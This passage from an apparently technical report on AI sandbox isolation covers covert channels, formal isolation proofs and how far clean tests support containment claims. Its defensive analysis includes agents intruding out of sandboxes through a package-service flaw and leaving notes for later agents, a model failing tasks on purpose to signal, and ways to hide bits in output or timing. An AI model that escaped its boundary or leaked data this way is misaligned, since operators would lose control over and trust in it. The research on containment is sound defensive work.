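Paraphrasing can also damage the answer. Some rewrites changed the facts, for example by saying that logs were under active review when the original said they were available. Paraphrasing is poorly suited to computer code, figures or legal wording, where small changes can matter. If the sender signals by choosing which facts to mention, a faithful paraphrase will preserve the signal.

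A fixed format removes the sender's choices instead of disturbing them. A form with five questions and four possible answers to each can carry at most 10 bits, however the sender fills it in, but it leaves no room for an explanation or an unexpected finding. Less drastic measures, such as sorting lists and having a program standardise the layout of code, remove some arbitrary choices with little inconvenience to the user. They don't set a firm limit on the hidden message unless someone can count the choices that remain.

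A quota limits the number of answers or tokens. It leaves each answer intact, but users who reach it have to wait or do without. The table below compares these options for a system that gives 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each per day, except where noted.

| Output | Most it can hide in a day | Time to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, one bit per token | 125 kilobytes | Less than one answer |
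| Free text with recomputation, 0.02 bits per token | 2.5 kilobytes | 7 answers |
| A form with five questions and four options each | 1.25 kilobytes | 13 answers |
| Yes or no | 125 bytes | 128 answers |
| Yes or no, at most ten answers a day | 10 bits | 13 days |

The recomputation row applies only to a tampered server, while the forms and quotas also limit the model. Even the last row doesn't make every secret safe, because one bit is enough to reveal a diagnosis. The operator would do better to keep such secrets out of the system.

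### People who act on the output

Even when only people inside a closed laboratory receive the model's answers, those people can carry information out. An engineer may publish code that the model wrote, and a manager may approve a purchase that it recommended. They can pass on a hidden message without knowing it is there. Copying text word for word preserves everything in it, while a yes-or-no decision based on the model's advice can pass on up to one bit. The claim therefore has to list these people's actions as a permitted flow.

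The receiver's actions can also provide evidence of a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues propose comparing the suspected receiver with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The tester measures how much the message improves each agent's performance on a task, then subtracts the sentinel's improvement from the receiver's. A positive difference suggests that the message contains something only the receiver can use.

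The results from Dineen and colleagues fit this pattern. The gap of about 73 percentage points between receivers with and without memory of earlier rounds reveals a channel in messages that the monitor approved. This method works even if the wording shows no statistical anomalies, but the tester needs access to the suspected receiver and has to guess which task the hidden message would help with. It can't rule out a message to an unknown person who reads a published result and acts on it months later.

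For such receivers, the operator has to limit what the readers may pass on. An operator might claim that two named evaluators read the answers in a closed room and release only a pass or fail for each of 40 tasks. Those results can carry at most 40 bits. A model that can fail a task on purpose could use all of them, so an operator who needs a lower limit could publish only the total number of passes. With 41 possible totals, the limit would fall to about 5.4 bits, but outsiders would no longer learn which tasks the model could do.

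## What formal isolation proofs guarantee

The number of possible totals limits how much information a published total of passes can leak, so we can calculate the limit without testing the model. A formal isolation proof applies this kind of reasoning to a whole computer system.

### Noninterference on a two-state machine

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the standard property, noninterference, in 1982. They treated a computer as a machine that moves from one state to another as its users act on it. For an isolation claim, the AI system is the secret side and the outside is the observer. Take any sequence of actions by both, delete everything the AI system did, and run the rest from the same starting state. The property holds if the observer sees the same thing both times, whatever the sequence. In symbols, for every sequence *a*,

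view(*a*) = view(purge(*a*)).

Here purge(*a*) is the sequence without the AI system's actions, and view is everything the outside sees.

Suppose a machine is either idle or busy, and starts idle. The AI system has one action, "switch", which changes the machine from idle to busy or back. The outside has one action, "look", which makes a display show a word.

In one design, the display always shows "on". If the actions are switch, look, switch, switch, look, an outside observer sees "on" twice. Removing the AI system's switches leaves two looks, and the observer still sees "on" twice. The same is true of every sequence, because the display doesn't depend on the machine's state. Noninterference therefore holds, even though the AI system constantly changes that state.

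In another design, the display shows the current state. An outside observer sees "busy" after "switch, look" but "idle" after "look" alone. This one example proves that noninterference fails. The AI system can send one bit per look by choosing whether to switch beforehand.

Because nobody can check infinitely many sequences one by one, provers establish a fact about each step, such as "a switch never affects what a look displays", and show that it extends to sequences of any length.

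The always-on design also shows how a system can leak information despite a correct proof. Suppose the display takes two milliseconds to respond when the machine is idle and three when it is busy. The proof is still valid, because the mathematical description includes only the word on the display. But an outsider with a good clock can tell from the delay whether the machine is busy, and so receives one bit per look.

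Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference property covers only the secret side's actions, so it can hold even when data already stored on the machine leaks. For example, if the display showed the first bit of a key that was on the machine from the start, deleting the AI system's actions would not change the display. Noninterference would therefore hold even though that bit leaked. A sandbox often contains credentials before the agent starts, so its reviewer needs a property that compares two runs with different stored secrets, much like the two-secret test for side channels.

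The strict property also forbids every useful answer, so proofs often use a variant with a list of permitted flows. The list may let the AI system send data to a filter and the filter send data outside, without letting the AI system send data outside directly. A proof of this variant shows that everything the AI system sends outside goes through the filter, but not that the filter removes anything.

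### The seL4 proof

In 1981 the computer scientist John Rushby proposed the separation kernel, an operating-system core that makes programs on one computer behave as if each ran on its own machine. The programs can communicate only through channels the designer has listed. Such a kernel can be small enough to verify.

*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves that the seL4 kernel can prevent forbidden information flow between partitions of a machine, each containing some programs and their memory. The proof compares two runs that differ only in the contents of partitions that may not send to a given partition, the observer. After any number of steps, the observer's contents are the same in both runs. The proof assumes that every program is malicious, cooperates with the others and knows all of the system's code. It applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, while some earlier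 proofs applied only to a hand-written model of the code.

The work took 21 months and about 51 person-months. It also relied on an earlier proof that the C code meets its specification, and that proof had taken about 25 person-years. Almost half of the new effort, 23 person-months, went into making the specification more exact. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, explain why this is necessary. If a specification requires only that a function return some integer, a function that returns a secret integer satisfies it. The specification must therefore settle every choice whose result another program could see.

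The proof exposed channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when its last reference disappears, so a program that deleted its own reference could learn whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues therefore required whoever sets up the system to keep a spare copy of each reference that crosses between partitions.

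This requirement is one of the proof's assumptions, which fall into four groups:

- **Hardware.** The processor works as the model describes, and only one processor is in use. No device uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read or write memory without going through the processor.
- **Startup.** The code that loads the kernel leaves it in the correct initial state.
- **Configuration.** The permissions match the intended policy, the spare references exist, and every interrupt except the timer's is off. Programs must therefore keep checking devices for new data instead of waiting for a signal.
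- **Time.** Programs may know how much time has passed, and the proof does not cover leaks through fine differences in timing.

Murray and colleagues give two examples of what these assumptions leave out. A partition can delay the next one by making a request to the kernel just before its turn ends. If somebody moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small stores inside the processor) and forgot to clear them between turns, one partition could also leave a message there for the next. The proof might still hold, because the kernel never reads those registers.

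According to an seL4 announcement, the company Proofcraft has since completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* reports that a tool now also checks the compiler's output on some processor types, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. The proofs still assume that about 1,200 lines of startup code and, in the Arm example, 340 lines of assembly code are correct. They also assume that DMA devices are absent or well behaved, so in practice somebody has to verify the devices' drivers.

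### Time protection

*Time Protection* describes an attempt to close the timing channels that the seL4 proof leaves out. The design uses cache colouring for the large caches and gives each partition its own copy of the kernel. When one partition's turn ends, the kernel clears the small caches and other hidden state inside the processor core. Clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, which would itself be a signal, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before it starts the next partition. The kernel also stops one partition's devices from interrupting another.

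The researchers tested this on an Intel and an Arm processor, using a cooperating sender and receiver. The table gives some of their results in thousandths of a bit per observation. The last column gives the upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, of what shuffled data with no leak would produce.

| Shared part | No defence | Time protection | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
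| Intel, store of predicted jumps | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, first-level instruction cache | 2,500 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The defence worked well except on Intel's second-level cache, where the measured leak was 50.5 millibits per observation. At one observation every two milliseconds, that would amount to about 25 bits a second, enough to leak a 128-bit key in about five seconds. The researchers suspected the prefetcher, a part of the processor that loads data before a program requests it. With the prefetcher off, the measurement fell to 6.4 millibits, still above the chance limit of 4.1, which is evidence of a small remaining leak.

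The slowdown was modest. Switching between partitions on the Intel machine took about 30 microseconds instead of at most half a microsecond. If each turn lasts 10 milliseconds, switching takes about 0.3 percent of the time. Clearing every cache would have taken 271 microseconds. With half the cache and the fixed waiting time, one benchmark program on the Intel machine ran 5.5 percent slower and another was almost unaffected. One program on the Arm machine ran faster because the neighbouring program could no longer push its data out of the cache.

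The restrictions on use may be a bigger drawback than the lost speed. To confine a program that is trying to leak, the design requires either a single processor core or a schedule in which all cores work for the same partition at once. Otherwise, two programs could signal each other through their use of the connection to memory. For public clouds, *Time Protection* aims only to prevent side channels, because virtual machines there can communicate with the outside anyway.

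A proof of time protection has to work without knowing the hardware's exact behaviour, which manufacturers don't publish. Buckley and colleagues therefore recorded every memory address that a partition might touch, instead of predicting the exact order of access. If all these addresses stay within the partition's share and the hardware meets certain requirements, no order of access can leak information through the hardware that the model covers. The result is conditional because the researchers had not yet proved that seL4 itself meets the first condition. It also covers only one core and excludes physical signals such as heat.

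This work exposed a fault in the earlier design that the earlier measurements had not revealed. That design loaded shared kernel data into the cache at every switch to put the data into a predictable state. Buckley and colleagues found that this doesn't work reliably unless the designer knows exactly how the cache chooses what to discard.

Better hardware makes both the defence and the proof easier. Researchers have modified some processors based on RISC-V, an open processor standard, by adding an instruction that clears a core's hidden state. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, adapted the idea to a more complex core and measured a 1.0 percent loss of performance. They report full protection against timing channels on this core.

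Most servers, however, use Intel-type or Arm processors. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) notes that the Intel-type and Arm platforms his group evaluated could not clear some of this processor state, so some timing channels were impossible to close. A RISC-V research platform now has the necessary features, but the proof for seL4 remains unfinished. In September, *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported that the original plan had broken existing seL4 proofs in more than 685 places, not counting those the team had already repaired. A developer therefore cannot yet cite a completed proof that seL4 closes its timing channels.

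### Amazon's verified hypervisor

Many agent sandboxes run in virtual machines, so a proof about the hypervisor may be more useful to a reviewer than one about seL4. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) lists SeKVM, an earlier verified hypervisor, among the inspirations for Amazon's project.

The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program beneath the rest of Amazon's hypervisor. It controls access to each virtual machine's memory and processor state, and the rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, it runs on all Amazon cloud machines that use the company's Graviton5 processor. Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs, up from about 260,000 in December 2025. These establish the following properties:

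1. **Functional correctness.** The program does what its specification requires. It always finishes, has no runtime errors and does not misuse memory.
2. **Confidentiality.** An observer who monitors the system's actions cannot distinguish between different private states of a virtual machine, except through information that the rules allow it to release.
3. **Integrity.** Operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

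The proofs don't yet cover the whole program. Chong and colleagues write that the system behaves as specified for "all operations", but their list of what the proofs cover so far is narrower. It includes the main requests for managing virtual machines and some of the handling of memory faults. They have not yet verified the management of PCI devices, a category that includes most network cards and accelerators, or the component that delivers interrupts to virtual machines. Saidi adds that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, so reviewers could check the exact theorems instead of relying on summaries.

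Confidentiality in this sense protects a virtual machine's data from others. A machine with an open internet connection, as in Irregular's exercises, could send its own data out without violating any of the three properties. The proof supports the claim that an agent can't get out through the verified parts of the hypervisor, but the reviewer still has to check the other routes out.

To limit timing channels, Amazon relies on how it allocates hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that different customers' virtual machines never share first- or second-level caches, or threads on the same group of processor cores. This sensible design rule removes several of the channels in the table above, but it is not one of the three proved properties, and a reviewer should ask about larger caches and the connection to memory. Because the rule concerns different customers,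 a developer who runs two sandboxes in one account should also ask whether it applies between them.

### Data diodes

A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a light source on one side to a light detector on the other. Nothing on the receiving side can send light back, so no software fault or wrong setting can reverse the flow.

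A data diode's value for an isolation claim depends on its direction. If it points into the boundary, it can deliver documents and software without giving the AI system a way to reply. If it points out, it can deliver logs to a monitoring team and protect the system from interference, but it is an outbound channel and belongs on the list of permitted flows. A diagram labeled only "data diode" doesn't show which direction the data flows.

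A diode makes ordinary work harder because the receiver can't confirm that a file arrived or ask for a missing part, so the sender has to repeat data or add redundancy. An agent behind an inward diode also can't request a software package.

Manufacturers can have diodes certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The manufacturer defines the product, its security claim and the conditions in which customers should use it. For a diode, the main claim is that no data can pass from the receiving side to the sending side. A laboratory examines the design, documentation and tests and looks for weaknesses, going into more depth at higher certification levels. Murray and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that even the highest levels did not require a proof about the implementation. The lack of a proof matters less for a simple optical link than for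 a kernel, since an inspector can see that the return path is missing.

The certificate covers only the product, not how the customer installs it. A second cable, a maintenance port connected to both sides or a diode fitted backwards would make the claim false even though the certificate was still correct. The tester should therefore trace every cable and send a marker in the forbidden direction while an observer watches the other end.

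Software can enforce a one-way rule too, but Sison's September talk shows how a signal can travel backwards. Suppose an outside program writes documents into shared memory and an AI system may only read them. Reading changes what is in the cache, so the outside program can later tell from its own speed which parts the AI system read. The AI system can therefore send a message by choosing what to read. Copying the documents into separate memory closed this channel in tests on seL4, with an overhead of about 19 to 34 percent per page of memory.

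### Where AI hardware falls

An inference server usually has many processor cores and several accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. The accelerators have their own memory and internal software, and large programs called drivers control them. Several users' requests may share one accelerator.

None of the proofs described here covers such a server as a whole. Accelerators normally use DMA, which the seL4 proofs assume is absent or harmless. Time protection concerns the processor's caches and similar state, and its conditional proof assumes a single core. Amazon's proofs don't yet include the management of PCI devices. AWS says its virtual machines access accelerators through a pass-through connection, which lets them interact with the device directly. Isolation then depends partly on the device itself. If two users share an accelerator, these proofs don't rule out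 a channel through data left in its memory or changes in its speed.

The sandbox is a better candidate for an isolation proof because it often runs on an ordinary processor, separate from the inference server, and many tasks need no accelerator. A developer could put it in a virtual machine on verified software and give it only the devices it needs. The proof would then cover some of the ways an agent might break out to the host, which is useful even if no proof covers the inference server. The harness, the permitted services and the connection to the model would still need the checks described in earlier sections.

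### Isolation as an assumption

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, released in October 2026, describes a system whose proofs assume isolation rather than establish it. An agent bound by a contract works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and must attach a mathematical proof to each request to use a tool. The Airlock determines what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and carries out the request only if the proof is correct.

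In the paper's example, an agent arranges a family's trip. It may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send the passport only to a designated consulate. If a message tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the Airlock blocks the transfer because no valid proof can show that the address is approved. The Airlock doesn't need to detect that the message is an attack. The researchers prove that the terms hold for every agent, including a malicious one, and have checked the proof in Lean.

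This result depends on the agent having no channel to the world except the contract's tools. If the sandbox also had an open internet connection, the agent could forward the messages it had retrieved to anyone, without making a request for the Airlock to check. The theorem would still be correct, but it would not apply to that system. The researchers argue that somebody needs to justify the isolation only once for each system, before anyone chooses an agent. Both parties can also verify the Airlock's software through remote attestation, a signed report of what a machine is running. The report identifies the software but can't show that it has no flaws.

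Even with perfect isolation, the permitted tools can carry information out. If the agent may set a hotel spending limit at any whole number of euros from 1 to 2,000, and the hotel sees that number, one booking can carry almost 11 bits. The budget rule doesn't prevent this. The passport is safer because the agent never receives its contents and so can't encode them.

The table compares the methods. The diode is included because its guarantee also comes from the design, although certification is not a mathematical proof.

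| Method | Property shown | Main assumptions | Routes not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 information-flow proof | Partitions learn nothing about each other's contents except through permitted flows | Correct hardware, startup and configuration; DMA absent or harmless | Timing, unmodelled hardware state, external devices |
| Conditional proof of time protection | No leak through the modelled processor state | The kernel keeps each partition to its own addresses; hardware can clear or divide its state; one core | Memory connections, accelerators, heat and other physical signals |
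| Nitro Isolation Engine | Correct behaviour, confidentiality and integrity for the verified operations | Correct Rust compiler and hardware | PCI device management, the virtual machine's own network traffic |
| Data diode | No data passes backwards through the device | Correct product, installed the right way round | Other cables, ports, radio and people |
| *Proof-Carrying Contracts* | Tool requests keep to the contract | The agent is isolated; tools behave as described | Any channel outside the tools, information carried by permitted requests |

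### Turning assumptions into tests

These proofs are about models, and real machines can leak information through channels the models omit. The seL4 confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, but seL4's own list of assumptions includes the comment, "We know this not to be the case." A developer who cites the proof to rule out a timing leak has misunderstood what it covers.

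But proofs about models have revealed faults in real designs, including the deletion channel in seL4 and the unreliable cache defence in time protection. They also narrow the tester's job, because the tester can leave most of the kernel's code alone and concentrate on the assumptions. For a sandbox on seL4, these lead to specific tests:

- List every device that can use DMA, and confirm that it is off or that somebody has verified its driver.
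- Compare the running permissions and interrupt settings with those in the proof.
- Write a marker into every register and other store that the processor manual lists, then try to read it from the next partition.
- Run a cooperating sender and receiver, and measure how much passes between them through timing.
- Check that the kernel's version and build settings are the ones to which the proof applies.

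If the machine fails any of the first three tests or the last one, the proof does not apply to it in its current state. A timing signal could refute the developer's isolation claim without contradicting the seL4 proof.

Some assumptions are much harder to test than others. A tester can check the interrupt settings in minutes, but can't completely check the assumption that the hardware works correctly, because it covers billions of transistors. The tester can look up the manufacturer's published errors for that processor and repeat the timing measurements on the same processor model, but still has to trust the manufacturer for most of the assumption. A developer who relies on a proof should list each assumption beside the test that supports it, and write "not tested" where there is none.

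## How far clean test results support the claim

If a tester runs 1,000 trials and sees no leak, the result puts an upper limit on how often the system leaks, provided the trials are independent and resemble later use. An agent looking for a way out breaks both conditions, so the same 1,000 trials provide much weaker evidence about it.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of a leak in one trial, and assume that it is the same in every trial. The chance that *n* independent trials all pass without a leak is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the highest *p* that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty:

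(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who has run 1,000 clean trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is at most about 0.3 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report an operation without complications, and credited it to the statistician Hanley. The paper advises using it for more than 30 cases.

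That figure assumes that the tester would notice every leak. If the test has a sensitivity of *s*, a trial produces a noticed leak with probability *ps*, and the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*ns*).

With 1,000 trials and a sensitivity of 0.9, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 0.33 percent, so an evaluation of 10,000 runs could still contain 33 leaks. But sensitivity is also an estimate. In the earlier example, observers noticed 18 of 20 planted leaks, which put the lower bound on sensitivity at 72 percent. Using that bound raises the limit to 0.42 percent. Because either the sensitivity or the leak rate could fall outside its 95 percent bound, the tester can claim only 90 percent confidence in the combined figure. For leaks through shared storage, where the lower bound on sensitivity was about 10 percent, the limit would be 3 percent.

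The 95 percent limit is an upper bound on the leak rate, and treating it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns. Suppose an operator must choose between an old sandbox that leaked three times in 1,000 trials and a new one that did not leak in 100 trials. The upper limits are about 0.8 percent for the old sandbox and 3 percent for the new one. An operator who compared only these limits would choose the sandbox that is known to leak, just because it had been through more trials.

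### Waiting for a leak or testing the channel

Anthropic's review found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000. At that rate, the chance that 1,000 runs would show nothing is

(1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

A tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one intrusion. A single attempt to open a public web page from an affected machine would have revealed the open path.

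A visible leak requires both an open path and an agent that uses it. Let *q* be the share of runs with an open path, and *u* the chance that an agent visibly uses the path in such a run. Runs without a visible leak limit only the product *qu*. A tester can limit *q* itself by trying to connect, because the result doesn't depend on what the agent does. If a tester tries at the start of each of 1,000 runs and every attempt fails, the rule of three limits *q* to at most about 0.3 percent, at least for the path tested.

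The 96 percent figure depends on how many of the reviewed runs had an open path, which Anthropic has not published. The rate of 4 in 100,000 is an average that includes any runs without one. If 10,000 runs had an open path, the intrusion rate among them was 0.06 percent, and 1,000 such runs would have about a 55 percent chance of showing no intrusions. If only 1,000 runs had one, that chance falls to 0.2 percent. Four of the six intrusions came from a single scenario, so the result would also depend heavily on which scenarios the tester ran. The calculation assumes that the tester looks only for intrusions. A tester who searched the logs for any outside connection, however harmless, would probably have found the fault sooner.

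A connection attempt reveals a way out only if the tester thinks to try that path, tries it as the agent would, and does so while it is open. The most obvious attempt, an ordinary internet connection, would have failed in OpenAI's sandboxes, even though there was a way out through a flaw in the package service. When the route is known, testing it is therefore far more efficient than waiting for an agent to use it, and an operator can do so before any agent has had the chance to cause harm.

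### When the agent is looking for a way out

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and repeated tests of a boundary are often not independent. A firewall that blocks a packet will normally block an identical packet a second later, so 1,000 copies of one probe amount to little more than one trial. Agent runs have the same problem. If a tester spreads 1,000 runs over 20 scenarios, and the scenario alone determines whether a leak occurs, the tester has only 20 trials. The upper limit on the share of leaking scenarios is then about 14 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

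Runs can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left notes that later agents read, so a later attempt could build on earlier ones. When the chance of success rises with experience, clean results from the first hundred runs don't set an upper bound on the success rate in the next hundred.

The rule also treats the tests as a random sample of what will happen in use, but an agent may not act at random. Suppose a firewall has a bug that lets through one in every billion possible packets. A tester who sends 1,000 random packets has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. An agent that can work out from the firewall's settings which packets get through needs to send only one.

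Clean test results can't rule out an unknown flaw that lies outside the attempts the tester has made. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes this point formally. If a tester checks a finite list of cases, fixed in advance, and approves any program that passes them all, someone who knows the list can write a program that behaves correctly in those cases and misbehaves in all others. The tester will approve it every time, even if the list grows and the program changes at each stage.

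Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that such a program is unlikely to arise by accident. The proof also assumes an unlimited number of possible cases, while a real sandbox has a finite number, though far more than anybody can try. Keeping the list of test cases secret and choosing them at random would defeat this particular construction. The rule of three would then put an upper bound on the share of cases in which the program misbehaves, but not on how often an adversary brings about one of those cases.

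The rule does suit accidental faults, such as a firewall that sometimes fails to load when a sandbox starts. It can also apply to a particular model on a fixed mix of tasks, if the runs don't influence one another. When the concern is deliberate escape, it is better to report a clean result in terms of the testers' effort. "Two testers with full access to the settings spent 200 hours and found no way out" is more informative than a failure rate, because the reader can judge whether an agent might try harder or know more.

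### Very low failure rates

In 1969 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. This is true unless a tester can check every possible input. The form described earlier, with five questions and four options each, can be filled in only 1,024 ways, so a tester could check that a filter handles every one correctly. Few parts of a boundary have so few possible inputs, and for the rest the tester has to infer a failure rate from a sample.

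Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how little a sample can show when the required failure rate is very low. Their main example was the civil aircraft rule of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. The rule is not absurd, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of a single such failure over 30 years.

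They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. For an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, it would first have to run for 10⁹ hours without failing, or about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 identical copies at once would still take about 114 years.

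Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the system had been tested for 22 times as long as it could then be expected to run before failing again. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A boundary flaw that rare would almost never appear by accident, but an agent that discovered it could use it at will.

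A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired system requires new tests. A few clean attempts after a repair can be misleading, as with OpenAI's rebuilt package service.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives such pessimistic results partly because it assumes the observer starts out knowing nothing. They accepted that a reviewer usually knows something about the design, but found that the conclusion then depends mostly on this prior knowledge. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, the observer must essentially have believed it beforehand. A good record with similar products helps less than one might expect, because nobody has a reliable measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

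This is a reason to prefer isolation designs that justify confidence before testing starts. A reviewer who has confirmed that a machine contains no network hardware has good grounds to believe it can't send packets, and a short test adds a useful check. A firewall with thousands of rules gives no such grounds, and no practical amount of clean testing will make up for that.

Another response is to require less reliability from each part. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower rate had to add separate safety mechanisms.

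As with OpenAI's two network layers, the benefit depends on how independent the mechanisms are. In experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the others. Two firewalls from different suppliers might both mishandle the same unusual packet, but a firewall and a missing cable are much less likely to share a weakness.

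Littlewood and Strigini considered design faults that appear unpredictably. A capable agent may search for faults in the boundary around it, so their results overstate how much confidence clean tests justify in that boundary.

### Why one log cannot show an information leak

Some rules are easy to check against a record of what a system did. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example "The system may not write to the network after reading a file." One log that contains a file read followed by a network write shows that the system broke this rule, whatever happened in other runs. The paper calls such a rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of a single run.

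Noninterference requires that secrets inside a system not affect what an outsider can observe. It is not a trace property, because a reviewer can't check it by looking at each run separately. Suppose a log shows that a sandbox asked a mirror for package A. If the sandbox always asks for A, the request reveals nothing about the secrets inside. If it asks for A when the first digit of a key is 0 and for B when the digit is 1, the same request reveals that digit. The log is the same in both cases, so a reviewer can tell them apart only by comparing runs with different keys. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule like this, which applies to the whole set of a system's possible runs, a hyperproperty.

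The precise claim drafted earlier for a hypothetical exercise contains both kinds of rule. "No packet may reach an unlisted address" is a trace property, and one captured packet to such an address refutes it. The limit on covert channels is a hyperproperty, because it concerns how an observer's view changes with what happens inside the boundary. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez, 2013) explains that the standard logics for describing a program's behaviour over time refer to one run at a time and cannot express noninterference. A monitor that checks each log separately has the same limitation, however many logs it reads.

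Two runs are enough to refute some information-flow rules. For example, if a system must look the same from outside whatever its secrets are, two runs that differ only in the secret but produce different output show that it breaks the rule. Clarkson and Schneider prove that such a rule is equivalent to a trace property of two copies running side by side. A tester can therefore run the earlier two-secret comparison on two copies of a sandbox at once and raise an alarm when their outputs first differ. If the software makes random choices, both copies must use the same seed, or harmless differences will set off the alarm.

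To test for a leak that depends on the key, the tester should count independent pairs of runs that used different keys. A thousand logs from runs that all used the same key give no direct evidence about this kind of leak because they allow no comparison between keys. If half of the runs used one key and half another, the tester could form 250,000 pairs, but only 500 of them would be independent. If none of those 500 pairs differed, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.6 percent on how often such a pair would differ. That limit covers only the two keys tested, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

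Checking other rules requires comparing more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider consider a secret divided into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If a system outputs a different share in each run, a reviewer needs the logs from all *k* runs to see that the secret has leaked. An agent that runs repeatedly with the same password could leak it this way, so a reviewer should examine all the runs that share a secret together.

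No finite number of runs can show that a system breaks certain rules. One such rule requires that everything an observer sees remain possible whatever the secret activity was. A combination of activity and output that has not appeared after a million runs might still appear in the next one.

A rule that a program's possible outputs must not depend on a secret can also permit a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. The program satisfies the rule because it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. But if it makes each choice a third of the time, its output matches the secret bit two-thirds of the time. Each output then reveals about 0.08 bits, and an observer who takes the majority of 100 outputs will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

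Suppose a program can choose among several outputs, one of which is the secret bit, and an update leaves it always outputting that bit. The updated program breaks the rule against leaking the secret, even though the old version could have produced the same outputs. Removing some of a system's behaviour can never violate a trace property, but it can violate an information-flow property, so a tester should compare the software's behaviour under different secrets again even after a change that only restricts what it does. A developer should also state the claim as a limit on the rate of leakage, which repeated measurements can contradict, rather than as a statement about which outputs are possible.

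### What the computability argument rules out

Some researchers argue that containing a sufficiently advanced AI system is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its version of the argument on the halting problem, which is determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can solve this for every program and input.

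Alfonseca and colleagues suppose there is a perfect checker, which can always tell whether a program will harm people. They take any program *T* and build a new one that runs *T* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when *T* stops, so anyone with the checker could use it to find out whether *T* stops. Since no procedure can do that for every *T*, the perfect checker cannot exist. They also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no control procedure can contain it.

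The proof is sound, and it still works if we replace "does something harmful" with "sends a packet outside". No tool can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will try to leak data.

But an isolation claim doesn't need such a tool. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when they would be harmful and allows them otherwise. The hard part is telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Removing every connection blocks both, so nobody has to predict what the machine's program will do. The theorem is therefore narrower than the paper's title. Alfonseca and colleagues do mention complete isolation, such as a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio waves), but object that it would give up the benefits of the system. Their proof also relies on isolation, because it assumes that running *T* cannot harm anyone when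 *T* has no contact with the outside world.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes a further objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones and can write them so that their behaviour is easier to verify. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. This objection applies well to a small firewall or a verified kernel, but less well to a large language model, which nobody designed to be easy to verify. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

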